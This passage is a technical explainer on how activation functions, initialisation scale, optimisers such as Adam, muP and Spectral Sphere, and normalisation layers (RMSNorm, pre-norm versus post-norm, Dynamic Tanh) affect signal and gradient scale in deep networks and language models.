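By this argument, very deep tanh networks also need somewhat smaller inputs than shallow ones, so the best scale isn't always exactly one. With ten tanh layers, the coefficient reaches 5 when the inputs have a quadratic mean of about 1.5. With a hundred layers, it reaches 5 at about 0.5 and is roughly 3,600 at unit scale. This is why the 100-layer tanh network in the previous section had badly distorted gradients at s = 1 even though its forward scale stayed almost steady. If every layer preserves the forward scale, each tanh layer multiplies the gradient's variance by the square of that layer's coefficient. This factor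 is 1.18 at unit scale and almost exactly 1 at a scale of 0.1.

### Why ReLU tolerates a wrong scale

ReLU bends only at zero, and zero stays in the same place when all inputs are multiplied by a positive number. This is the homogeneity that gave ReLU a single correct weight variance at every scale. It has the same effect on the nonlinearity coefficient. Multiplying the inputs by c leaves every slope at 0 or 1, while the input variance and the output variance both grow by c², so the factors cancel. The coefficient is

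$$\sqrt{\frac{1/2}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)}} \approx 1.21$$

at a scale of 0.001 and at a scale of 1,000. Philipp concludes that ReLU networks depend less on scale stability and are more forgiving of poor design choices.

ReLU can still become pseudo-linear if its inputs are too far to one side of zero. If they are all positive, ReLU is the identity, and if they are all negative, it outputs only zeros. This depends on the mean of the inputs relative to their spread, which rescaling the inputs does not change. A milder form of this occurs in ordinary ReLU networks. Because ReLU's outputs are never negative, later neurons acquire constant offsets and vary less around them, which makes each successive layer closer to linear. The coefficient of a plain ReLU network therefore grows only in proportion to its depth, instead of by 21% per layer.

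A whole layer is also homogeneous only if its biases are zero. A bias of 1 is small compared with weighted sums of around 100 but dominates sums of around 0.01, so scale can still affect where the neurons bend in a network with biases.

### Functions that amplify scale errors

An activation function can have a constant nonlinearity coefficient and still handle scale badly. Squaring, for example, has a coefficient of √2 at every scale, but multiplying its input by c multiplies its output by c².

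Gated units behave in a similar way. A gated unit computes two sets of weighted sums from the same input, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the two results neuron by neuron:

$$\text{output} = f(Ax) \odot (Bx)$$

A and B are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Many current language models use units like this in their feed-forward branches, often with Swish as f. If f is ReLU, an input that is c times too large makes both factors c times too large, so the output is c² times too large. Swish gives about the same c² factor when inputs are very small or very large, because in those ranges it is nearly proportional to its input on each side of zero. With a sigmoid gate, the output is only about c times too large in those ranges, because the gate stays near 0.5 for small inputs and near 0 or 1 for large ones.

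If nothing corrects the scale, a stack of gated ReLU units behaves like the network with x² activations in the previous section. An initial scale of 1.1 would reach about 10⁴² after ten layers, beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers. In practice, transformers normalise the input to each feed-forward branch, which stops scale errors from passing into the next multiplication. Weight growth can still have a squared effect, since doubling both A and B quadruples the branch's output.

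Philipp uses the response to small errors to classify activation functions in general. Suppose the weights are set so that unit scale is preserved, and the inputs to one layer are 1% too large. The next layer's inputs are then too large by the following amount:

| Function | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| tanh | 0.46% |
| SELU | 0.78% |
| ReLU | 1% |
| Swish | 1.17% |
| Squaring, or a gated unit with ReLU | 2% |

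Errors die out when the figure is below 1% and grow when it is above. These errors can also differ between inputs, so growth makes some inputs much larger than others even when the average scale is right. Philipp found that networks with severe growth of this kind generally did much worse than others with a similar nonlinearity coefficient. With squaring, a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷ is enough to push the calculated scale out of the number format's range after about 30 layers. He used squaring only in networks with normalisation layers, because the others always overflowed or underflowed.

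### SELU

SELU is an activation function designed to make scale errors die out. Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{selu}(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda x & x > 0 \\ \lambda\alpha(e^x - 1) & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

with α ≈ 1.6733 and λ ≈ 1.0507. The constants follow from the requirement that normally distributed inputs with mean zero and variance one produce outputs with mean zero and variance one:

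1. Leaving out λ, the positive inputs contribute 0.399 to the mean output and the negative ones −0.238α. The two cancel if α = 0.399/0.238, or 1.673.
2. With this α, the variance before multiplication by λ is 0.906. Setting λ to 1/√0.906, or 1.051, raises it to one.

This makes mean zero and variance one a fixed point, so a layer that receives these values passes them on unchanged. The fixed point is also attracting. A variance of 1.10 falls to about 1.08 after one layer and 1.06 after two, and a variance that is too small rises towards one. This happens because the function's slope is slightly above one for positive inputs, which increases a small variance, and the curve flattens out at −1.76 for very negative inputs, which reduces a large variance.

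The calculation assumes that the weights into each neuron add up to 0 and that their squares add up to 1. Training soon breaks these conditions, so Klambauer and colleagues gave a computer-assisted proof of a more tolerant version. If the weights' sum is within 0.1 of zero, their sum of squares is between 0.95 and 1.1, and the activations have a mean within 0.1 of zero and a variance between 0.8 and 1.5, the network still approaches a stable point, with a variance between 0.80 and 1.49. They also proved that, for sums of squares between 0.8 and 1.25, SELU reduces variances between 3 and 16 and increases variances between 0.02 and 0.16. Doubling the weights raises the sum of squares from 1 to 4, far outside both ranges.

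One of the theorem's conditions, that each neuron's weights sum to zero, fails even before training. Klambauer and colleagues draw the weights by LeCun's rule, so the sum is zero only on average. Its standard deviation is 1, so only about 8% of neurons have a sum within 0.1 of zero. The sum affects the result only by multiplying the mean of the previous layer, which is close to zero, and this limits the effect. Still, the theorem does not strictly cover the networks in the experiments.

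Klambauer and colleagues compared SELU networks with six other kinds of fully-connected network on 121 small and medium-sized classification tasks. SELU networks had the best average rank. The SELU networks that did best on validation data averaged 10.8 layers, compared with 3.8 to 7.1 for the other types whose depth the paper gives in layers. On 75 tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples, random forests and support vector machines did better than any of the neural networks.

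On a test of predicting whether chemicals are toxic, the best SELU network scored 84.5 and the best one with layer normalisation scored 84.3, where 100 is perfect. SELU had a larger lead at 32 layers, scoring 82.5 against 80.4 for ReLU with the He rule and 76.0 for batch normalisation. These results suggest that SELU made plain networks easier to deepen, although greater depth brought little benefit on this task. The SELU networks also used their own form of dropout, a technique that randomly disables neurons during training, so the comparison does not isolate the activation function.

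Klambauer and colleagues also claimed that vanishing and exploding gradients are impossible in SELU networks. Philipp disputes this for exploding gradients. SELU's nonlinearity coefficient at unit scale is about 1.035, which is low but still compounds to 1.4 after ten layers and 5.6 after fifty, and the gradients grow with it. A plain ReLU network with the He rule keeps its gradients roughly constant, so replacing ReLU with SELU introduces exponential gradient growth even though values in the forward pass stay stable.

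SELU is still available in libraries such as PyTorch, but it did not become standard in large language models. These models generally use normalisation layers to control scale and activation functions such as Swish or the similar GELU.

### What happens when the weights grow

A network that starts at the right scale may not stay there. Philipp compared the overall length of the weights before and after training in his fully-connected networks. The length almost never shrank, stayed about the same in most networks, and grew by orders of magnitude in some. The growth depended heavily on the learning rate. Many learning rates gave nearly the same test error, so how much the weights grew was partly due to chance.

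If training triples all the weights in a ten-layer tanh network whose inputs start at unit scale in every layer, the scale does not grow without limit, because tanh outputs stay between -1 and 1. The inputs to the later layers settle at a quadratic mean of about 4.3, where the coefficient of tanh is 1.67, up from 1.085 at unit scale. By the product formula, the coefficient of the whole network rises from 2.3 to well over 100, far beyond the recommended range.

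In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, tripling the weights multiplies the output by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but every neuron is still active for exactly the same inputs. The nonlinearity coefficient doesn't change either, though the larger output can cause problems in the softmax loss.

The formula treats the trained weights as random, and Philipp found that it usually overestimates the coefficient after training. Growth in the inputs can even be useful. In some convolutional networks, he stretched the softplus function until it was almost linear over its initial inputs, and these networks had some of the lowest test errors among those using softplus. He attributes this to the inputs growing during training until they reached the function's bend, which restored some of the missing nonlinearity.

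Philipp argues that large weights in a tanh network make the gradient vanish for a typical input but explode on average, whereas the common account is only that saturation makes gradients vanish. As the weights grow, the gradient approaches zero for more and more inputs, but it becomes very large for the few that still fall on the steep part of the curve in every layer. Once the weights in a five-layer network are already large, quadrupling them reduces the share of such inputs by a factor of about 1,000 and increases their gradients by about the same factor. The quadratic mean of the gradient over all inputs therefore rises by a factor of about 32. Philipp never needed a learning rate high enough to make this kind of vanishing a practical problem, so his experiments do not show how often it harms real networks.

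## How a wrong scale distorts the loss and the learning rate

Rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases only multiplies its outputs by a constant, so its activation functions work equally well at any scale. Such a network can still learn badly at the wrong scale, because the softmax loss depends on the absolute size of the output scores and the effect of each gradient step depends on the size of the values inside the network.

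### The softmax loss at extreme scales

When all the scores are close to zero, the logarithm in the softmax loss is approximately log n plus the mean score, where n is the number of possible answers. When the scores are far apart, the largest exponential makes up almost the whole sum, and the logarithm is approximately the largest score. Philipp treats these two limits as loss functions in their own right:

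$$\ell_{\text{small}}(f, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f[i] - f[y] \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{large}}(f, y) = \max_i f[i] - f[y]$$

He leaves out the constant log n, which has no effect on the gradient.

Suppose a network gives ten possible answers these scores: 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −2. The scores have a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 1. The correct answer is the one with a score of 1, so the network's top choice is wrong. The table shows the loss after multiplying all ten scores by 0.01, 1 or 100.

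| Scale | Softmax loss | Small-scale form, plus log 10 | Large-scale form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2926 | 2.2926 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | −97.7 | 100 |

The gradient of the softmax loss with respect to a score is the probability the model assigns to that answer, minus one if the answer is correct. Gradient descent therefore lowers the scores of wrong answers and raises the score of the correct one.

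| Score at unit scale | Slope at 0.01 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (top choice) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 1 (correct answer) | −0.90 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| 0 (six answers) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At unit scale, training lowers the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer the most. At a scale of 0.01, it lowers the scores of all nine wrong answers about equally, whether or not the correct answer already ranks first, so examples the network gets right affect training as much as those it gets wrong. At a scale of 100, only the slopes for the top choice and the correct answer are far from zero. Once the correct answer leads by 5, a narrow lead at that scale, every slope is below 0.01 and the example has almost no further influence.

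### Output scale and test error

Philipp tested the effect on fully-connected ReLU networks with five weight matrices, a width of 100 and no biases. He trained them on waveform-noise, a synthetic dataset with 3,000 training examples, each consisting of 40 numbers that describe a wave from one of three classes. He set the initial weights by the He rule, which gives outputs near unit scale, then multiplied the variance of all the weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. He trained each version with the softmax loss and with each of its two limits, using 100 random seeds per combination and 40 learning rates per seed, for a total of 84,000 training runs. For each seed he kept the learning rate with the lowest validation error.

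The limiting losses served as a control. Multiplying the outputs by a constant multiplies these losses by the same constant, so the networks should learn the same way at every scale if the learning rate compensates. With the smallest weights, the learning rate has to be about 30,000 times higher than with the He rule, a value well within the search range. As expected, the test error under each limiting loss did not change with the weight variance.

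Under the softmax loss, the error did depend on the scale of the initial weights. Very large weights gave the same error as the large-scale loss, and very small ones gave the same error as the small-scale loss. The error was lowest when the outputs started near unit scale. The small-scale loss gave more than twice that lowest error, a gap that Philipp found surprising.

This is good evidence that the loss function caused the damage, because the control networks started with the same weights and outputs. It is much weaker evidence about the exact scale to aim for. With five weight matrices, changing the weight variance by a factor of 10 changes the outputs by a factor of 316. The nearest alternatives to unit scale were therefore hundreds of times smaller or larger, so the experiment cannot distinguish a scale of 1 from 0.1 or 10.

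The result may also not carry over to language models, which choose between tens of thousands of tokens. To give one token out of 50,000 a probability of 90% and split the rest equally among the others, a model has to score that token about 13 higher than the others. If the other scores are zero, the quadratic mean of all the scores is only 0.06, even though the prediction is sharp. For outputs like these, the gaps between the top scores are a better guide to the state of the loss than the quadratic mean.

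Philipp suspects that differences in output scale have distorted earlier comparisons between network designs. So in his main study of fully-connected networks, he measured each network's output scale before training and divided the outputs by that fixed number before applying the softmax.

### When only the biases learn

Philipp used the same correction in an experiment on the learning rate, so that the loss function could not cause any difference. He kept the same networks, dataset and range of weight variances, but added a bias vector, initially zero, after every weight matrix. Weights larger than the He rule prescribes did no harm, but smaller weights raised the test error to the level of random guessing, even with the best learning rate he found.

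In a layer z = Wh + b, the gradient for each bias in b equals the gradient at the matching element of z. The gradient for each weight is that same number times one of the input values in h, so small input values shrink the weight gradients relative to the bias gradients.

We can calculate the imbalance by multiplying all the initial weights by k while keeping the network's input, the zero biases and the random pattern of the weights unchanged.

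1. The values entering layer l change by a factor of $k^{l-1}$, and the network's outputs by $k^5$.
2. Dividing the outputs by their initial scale cancels the $k^5$, so the loss and its gradient with respect to the normalised outputs stay the same.
3. On the way back, this division multiplies the gradient by $k^{-5}$, and each weight matrix it passes through multiplies it by k. The gradient that arrives at layer l has changed by $k^{-5} \cdot k^{5-l} = k^{-l}$.
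4. The bias gradient changes by the same $k^{-l}$, and the weight gradient by $k^{-l} \cdot k^{l-1} = k^{-1}$.

The weight gradients thus change equally in every layer, while the bias gradients change more towards the output. With k = 0.1, which corresponds to a variance 100 times smaller, the factors are:

| Layer | Values entering the layer | Bias gradient | Weight gradient | Bias gradient relative to weight gradient |
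|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The ratio in the last layer changes by a factor of $k^{-4}$. Philipp gives this factor as $c^{-5}$, where c is his scaling factor, but that does not quite fit his set-up. His experiment multiplies the variance by c, so k is √c and the ratio changes by a factor of $c^{-2}$. If c multiplied the weights, the exponent would be −4. An exponent of −5 describes the last bias gradient on its own, or the ratio in a network where c is a fixed multiplier outside the trainable weights. His explanation holds with any of these exponents, because the imbalance grows rapidly as the weights shrink.

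No single learning rate suits both the weights and the biases. A gradient step changes the loss in proportion to the square of the gradient, so with k = 0.1 the influence of the last bias relative to the last weights grows by a factor of 100 million. If the rate is low enough to keep the bias from overshooting, the weights barely change. Training the last bias alone cannot teach the network to tell inputs apart, because that bias adds the same amount to a class's score for every input. When k is above one, the imbalance reverses and the biases barely change. This does little harm, because the weights hold most of what the network can learn.

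Both experiments used small networks, one dataset and plain gradient descent on small batches of examples. In Philipp's larger study, a wide range of learning rates gave good results on waveform-noise, but only a narrow range did on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which suggests that waveform-noise is an easy task. The experiments show why a wrong scale can ruin training under these conditions, but not how often it does so in larger networks.

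### What changes with Adam

Most large networks train with Adam or its close relative AdamW, which adapt the step for each weight separately. In the simplified form used by Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024), in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, the step is a ratio:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\text{weighted sum of recent gradients}}{\sqrt{\text{weighted sum of recent squared gradients}}}$$

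Here η is the learning rate. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, the ratio stays the same. Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so scaling the gradients does change the ratio when they are extremely small.

In the network with biases, Adam would reduce the imbalance without removing it. It would move every weight and bias by a similar amount, whatever the size of their gradients. A step changes the loss by the step times the gradient, so with equal steps the relative influence of the last bias changes by $k^{-4}$ instead of $k^{-8}$, which for k = 0.1 is a factor of 10,000 instead of 100 million. This is only a calculation, since Philipp ran the experiment with plain gradient descent.

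Adam also doesn't scale its steps to the size of the weights. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1% and a weight of 0.001 by 100%, so the scale of the weights still determines which learning rates work.

### Why wider networks need different settings

With random initial weights, the terms of each weighted sum partly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the width. But a gradient step on a single training example moves each weight in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so the resulting changes to the sum all have the same sign and don't cancel. If the input values are around 1 and Adam moves every weight by 0.001, each sum changes by about 1 when there are 1,000 inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it changes by about 10, which is much larger than the original unit-scale values.

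Maximal update parametrisation (μP) is a set of rules for initial weights and learning rates that prevents such changes from growing with width. Dey and colleagues list the rules for transformers trained with Adam. In the table, m is the network's width divided by the width of a reference network, and d is the width of one attention head.

| Setting | Standard practice | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of hidden weights | σ² | σ²/m |
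| Learning rate of hidden weights | η | η/m |
| Output scores | No correction | Divided by m |
| Attention scores | Divided by √d | Divided by d |

Attention scores need their own scaling rule because they also pass through a softmax, which sets how much each token draws on the others. Tiny scores give every token nearly equal weight, while huge scores give one token nearly all of it. Each score is a sum of d products, which partly cancel at first but can mostly have the same sign later in training, so dividing by √d may not be enough.

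With these rules, the best learning rate stays roughly constant as the width grows, so developers can search for it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

Dey and colleagues tested the same reasoning in networks where most of the hidden weights are permanently zero. If 99.2% of them are zero, each sum has about 1/125 as many terms, so both the values and their changes shrink. They corrected for this by making the weight variance and the learning rate 125 times larger than in the full network. With this correction, the best base learning rate in their GPT-style language models stayed near 2⁻⁶ at every level of sparsity, whereas it drifted under standard practice and ordinary μP. At 99.2% sparsity, the corrected models reached a loss 11.9% lower than standard practice and 1.9% lower than ordinary μP, so most of the gain came from μP's rules for width.

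### A limit on each matrix's largest gain

In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Greg Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein derive μP from their requirement that hidden values and their changes keep a fixed scale as the width grows. The derivation uses the largest gain that a weight matrix can have for any input, which is its RMS-to-RMS operator norm:

$$\|W\|_{\text{RMS}\to\text{RMS}} = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(Wx)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{in}}}{n_{\text{out}}}}\;\|W\|_2$$

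The last factor is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. The condition is that this norm stays between fixed bounds as the width grows, both for the weights and for each update. If either norm grows with width instead, training diverges in wide networks, which is why the updates under μP are called "maximal".

For random weights, the largest gain is only modestly above the typical one. A wide square matrix with LeCun's variance has a typical gain of 1 and a largest gain of about 2. For updates, the largest gain is the one that matters because training examples actually produce it. The update from a single example is the input vector multiplied by the gradient vector, and the resulting matrix amplifies that same input most. Yang and colleagues found that updates averaged over many examples keep much of this structure. In small image classifiers with 300 neurons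 per hidden layer, updates had fewer than 10 effective independent directions out of a possible 300, even for large batches.

Tiny changes to individual weights can have a large effect. In a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, initial weights of around 0.01 and updates of around 0.0001 can both have a largest gain of around one. Such an update changes each weight by only about 1%, but it can completely change the layer's values.

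The condition also leads to smaller initial weights in the output layer. Standard initialization makes these weights around 1/√n, where n is the width of the last hidden layer. Training tends to align the hidden values with the output weights, which can make the outputs up to √n times larger and push the softmax loss towards its large-scale form. Under μP the initial output weights are around 1/n, so a very wide network starts with outputs close to zero, and training then enlarges them.

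Small initial outputs are probably harmless if training can enlarge them quickly. Under μP, a modest update is enough because the hidden values are already at a normal scale. Philipp's finding that outputs should start near unit scale doesn't necessarily contradict this, since his small-scale networks had small values in every layer. With the smallest variance, all five weight matrices would have had to grow about 30-fold to bring the outputs to unit scale.

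Updates can also be too small. Under an older scheme, the neural tangent parametrisation, the learning rate falls so quickly with width that training barely changes the hidden values of very wide networks. When Yang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the same task, the relative change in hidden values declined with width under this scheme but stayed about the same under μP.

### Fixing the scale of the weights during training

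μP controls the initial weights and the size of each update, but the weights can still grow over thousands of steps. Growing weights raise the scale of the layer's values and make each update smaller relative to the weights. Tian Xie and colleagues try to prevent both effects with the Spectral Sphere Optimizer, which they introduced in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*. For every hidden weight matrix, it repeats three operations:

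1. Rescale the matrix so that its largest gain equals a chosen constant.
2. Among all updates of a fixed largest gain, find the one that reduces the loss fastest without changing the largest gain of the weights, to a first approximation.
3. Apply this update, multiplied by the learning rate.

Muon, another recent optimiser, holds the largest gain of the updates constant, but not that of the weights. MuonSphere adds the rescaling from step 1 to Muon and skips the search in step 2, which takes more computation. Xie and colleagues used each method to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens.

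| Optimiser | Steps to reach AdamW's final loss | Average benchmark accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 100% | 54.75% | 6.73 s |
| Muon | 88% | 55.26% | 6.88 s |
| MuonSphere | – | 56.19% | 6.95 s |
| Spectral Sphere | 81% | 56.35% | 7.67 s |

The choice of optimiser affected activation scale much more than accuracy. With AdamW, the RMS of the feed-forward values and the largest attention values reached about 100 times their size under the other optimisers. These values drifted mildly with Muon and stayed constant with Spectral Sphere. AdamW still came within two percentage points on accuracy, which suggests that this model tolerates large values well, probably because it normalises the input to every branch.

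Comparing Muon with MuonSphere comes closest to isolating the benefit of a fixed weight scale. Average accuracy rose by 0.93 points from Muon to MuonSphere, and the full Spectral Sphere method added only another 0.16. Spectral Sphere's extra computation offsets much of its saving in steps. It reached AdamW's final loss in about 92% of AdamW's training time, compared with about 90% for Muon. These figures may understate the speed of both methods, because Xie and colleagues used the best learning rate for AdamW, which was half the best rate for the other two. They recommend MuonSphere where limiting computation is the priority.

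The advantage was clearer in a stress test with 200 layers instead of 28. The loss spiked frequently with AdamW, while Spectral Sphere had the lowest loss and the smoothest training. In a series of models from 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the best learning rate stayed stable with Spectral Sphere but drifted with Muon and AdamW, although all three used μP's learning-rate scaling. Controlling the updates alone therefore did not make the best learning rate independent of width.

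Xie and colleagues also varied the constant in step 1 and got the lowest loss with a moderate value of about 2, which matches LeCun's rule for a square matrix of random weights. But they found that the residual stream remained the main source of unusually large values even with every hidden matrix held at a fixed scale.

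## What normalisation layers fix and what they leave free

Fixing the scale of the weights doesn't fix the scale of the activations, as the residual stream in Xie and colleagues' models shows. Each time the network runs, normalisation layers measure the scale of a set of activations and divide by it, so the next computation receives inputs of a standard size. How much of the network this covers depends on where the designer puts the layers.

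### Batch, layer and RMS normalisation

The three common methods differ mainly in which values they average over. Batch normalisation handles each neuron separately and averages over the inputs in the current training batch. Layer normalisation handles each input separately and averages over its neurons. RMS normalisation, or RMSNorm, does the same but skips the mean and divides by the quadratic mean. For neuron i of an input x, the formulas are

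$$\text{Batch: } \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i \qquad \text{Layer: } \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i \qquad \text{RMS: } \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{LQM}(x)^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

In the batch formula, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of neuron i across the batch. In the layer formula, μ and σ² are the mean and variance across the neurons of x. Training adjusts each neuron's gain γᵢ and offset βᵢ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

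Input B from the first section has the values 5, 1, 1 and 3 and a quadratic mean of 3. RMSNorm divides each value by 3, which gives 1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. Their squares are 2.78, 0.11, 0.11 and 1, which average exactly 1. The table also shows input A and the other two methods, with all gains set to one, all offsets set to zero and ε left out.

| Method | Input A: 1, 1, 1, −1 | Input B: 5, 1, 1, 3 | Quadratic means |
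|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −1, 0, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Layer | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 1.51, −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 | 1 and 1 |
| RMS | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1 | 1 and 1 |

Only layer normalisation and RMSNorm hold the quadratic mean of each input at one. Batch normalisation instead gives each neuron a variance of one across the batch, except for neurons whose value is the same for every input in the batch. It also subtracts each neuron's batch mean, which removes the constant offsets that Philipp calls neuron bias. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean over one input's neurons, so a neuron can keep a large offset across inputs.

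That difference may affect how fast a network learns. In *Beyond BatchNorm* (2021), Lubana, Dick and Tanaka analysed ten normalisation methods and trained hundreds of convolutional networks on small photographs. Networks learned faster if different inputs produced clearly different values in the last hidden layer at the start of training. Layer normalisation tended to make these values similar, and networks using it often converged slowly. Group normalisation splits the neurons into groups and normalises each one separately. Smaller groups kept inputs more distinct, but very small groups produced large gradients in the early layers, which could make training unstable.

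The averages that batch normalisation computes become unreliable when batches are small. Transformers generally use layer normalisation or RMSNorm, which need no information from other tokens or inputs.

### Why the input's scale drops out

If we multiply x by a positive number c, its quadratic mean r also grows by c. Ignoring ε and the gain,

$$N(cx) = \frac{cx}{c\,r} = \frac{x}{r} = N(x)$$

The layer's output, and therefore the loss, is the same for x and for cx. Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Differentiating both sides of L(cx) = L(x) with respect to x gives c·g(cx) = g(x), so

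$$g(cx) = \frac{g(x)}{c}$$

An input ten times larger thus gives the same output and receives a gradient ten times smaller. If the gradient at the output of RMSNorm is (1, 0, 0, 0), the gradient at input B is (0.102, −0.046, −0.046, −0.139). With the same output gradient and an input ten times B, (50, 10, 10, 30), every entry would be a tenth as large.

This gradient is also perpendicular to the input x, because a small step along x only rescales x, and rescaling doesn't change the loss.

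A normalisation layer therefore removes scale errors, whereas tanh only reduces them. It also cancels the scale of the weights just before it. Tripling such a weight matrix leaves the normalised output unchanged but makes the gradient for the weights three times smaller, so a step of gradient descent is nine times smaller relative to the weights. The layer does not cancel the scale of the weights just after it, so if they grow, the values they produce grow too.

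### The learned gain and very small inputs

A normalisation layer sets the quadratic mean to one, then multiplies each neuron's value by a learned gain γᵢ. If training raises every γᵢ to 2, every output has a quadratic mean of 2. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average mean square after RMSNorm equals the average of the squared gains, whatever the scale of the input. The proof assumes that no neuron is systematically larger than the others. Without that assumption, the output scale can vary between inputs. With gains of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the quadratic mean after RMSNorm is 1.73 for input A and 2.56 for input B, because B has its largest value in the neuron with the largest gain.

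The constant ε matters when the input is very small. An input with quadratic mean q leaves RMSNorm with a quadratic mean of

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The next table uses ε = 10⁻⁶. Its last column gives the factor by which the layer multiplies the part of the gradient perpendicular to the input.

| Quadratic mean of the input | Quadratic mean of the output | Factor for the gradient |
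|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 707 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 995 |

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the layer stops normalising when the input's scale falls below about 0.001, and instead multiplies the input by roughly 1,000. An input ten times smaller then gives an output almost ten times smaller. With ε = 10⁻⁵, this happens at a larger input scale, and an input of scale 0.001 gives an output of scale 0.30.

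A smaller ε would extend the range but allow larger gradient factors. Without ε, the gradient factor is 1/q, which has no upper limit as the input approaches zero. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a positive ε as essential for keeping the backward pass bounded. In the table, the factor cannot exceed 1,000.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

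In a residual network, the position of the normalisation layers determines which activations stay at unit scale. Apart from the effect of the learned gain, post-norm keeps the residual stream itself at a root mean square of one, while pre-norm keeps only the input to each branch at that scale. A pre-norm network rescales the stream only once, in a final normalisation layer before the output scores.

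A 12-layer transformer, which has 24 branches, illustrates the trade-off. We again assume that the stream starts at a scale of 1 and that every branch adds an uncorrelated output of scale 1. In post-norm, each addition raises the stream's scale to √2, and the normalisation divides it by √2 to return it to 1. That division shrinks everything already in the stream, including the original token values, and the gradient that passes straight back along the stream. After 24 additions, the original token values and this gradient have both been multiplied by (1/√2)²⁴, or 1/4,096.

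| After 24 branches | Post-norm | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity held at one | The stream | The input to each branch |
| Quadratic mean of the stream | 1 | 5 |
| Relative update size of the last branch | 1 | 0.20 |
| Share of the starting values left in the stream | 1/4,096 | 1/5 |
| Factor for the gradient straight along the stream | 1/4,096 | 1/5 |

In pre-norm, the gradient passes through all the additions unchanged, and only the final normalisation divides it by 5. The post-norm gradient can also flow back through the branches, so it doesn't necessarily vanish, but it then depends on a long chain of attention and feed-forward computations. Pre-norm became the usual choice because it trains more stably. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) cites this 2020 finding as settled.

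The drawback of pre-norm is that later branches make smaller relative updates, down to 0.20 here. The gradient that passes back through a late branch is also smaller, because the normalisation in front of the branch divides the gradient by the size of the stream. In a very deep network, a late layer can become almost an identity function, which copies its input to its output. Byun and colleagues call such layers costly identity mappings, following earlier work that named the problem the curse of depth.

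Lubana and colleagues proved that normalising each branch's output also makes the stream's variance grow by at most a constant amount per layer, and a 56-layer convolutional network matched the prediction. Weight normalisation, which gives each neuron's incoming weights a fixed length, does not prevent faster growth, because a branch's output still grows with its input. In standard residual networks with weight normalisation, the variance doubled at every layer and the loss diverged.

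### Replacing normalisation with a bounded function

Normalisation layers cost time because they have to compute an average for every token before they can rescale it. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh, which needs no averages. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, followed in December with Derf, which replaces tanh with the error function erf and adds a learned shift s:

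$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Derf}(x) = \gamma\,\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta$$

The error function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, like tanh, but it approaches its limits faster. Both α and s are single numbers for the whole layer. The idea came from the observation that layer normalisation in trained networks often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve, because tokens with extreme values have a large standard deviation and so are divided by a larger number.

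A bounded function limits large values, but it is not scale-invariant. The table shows the outputs of Dynamic Tanh (α = 0.5) and RMSNorm for input B at three scales.

| Input | RMSNorm | Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1 | 0.24, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |
| 5, 1, 1, 3 | 1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1 | 0.99, 0.46, 0.46, 0.91 |
| 50, 10, 10, 30 | 1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

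In the last row, the function has saturated, so the output no longer distinguishes the four neurons. Training can lower α to prevent this, but the same α applies to every token, even when their streams differ greatly in size.

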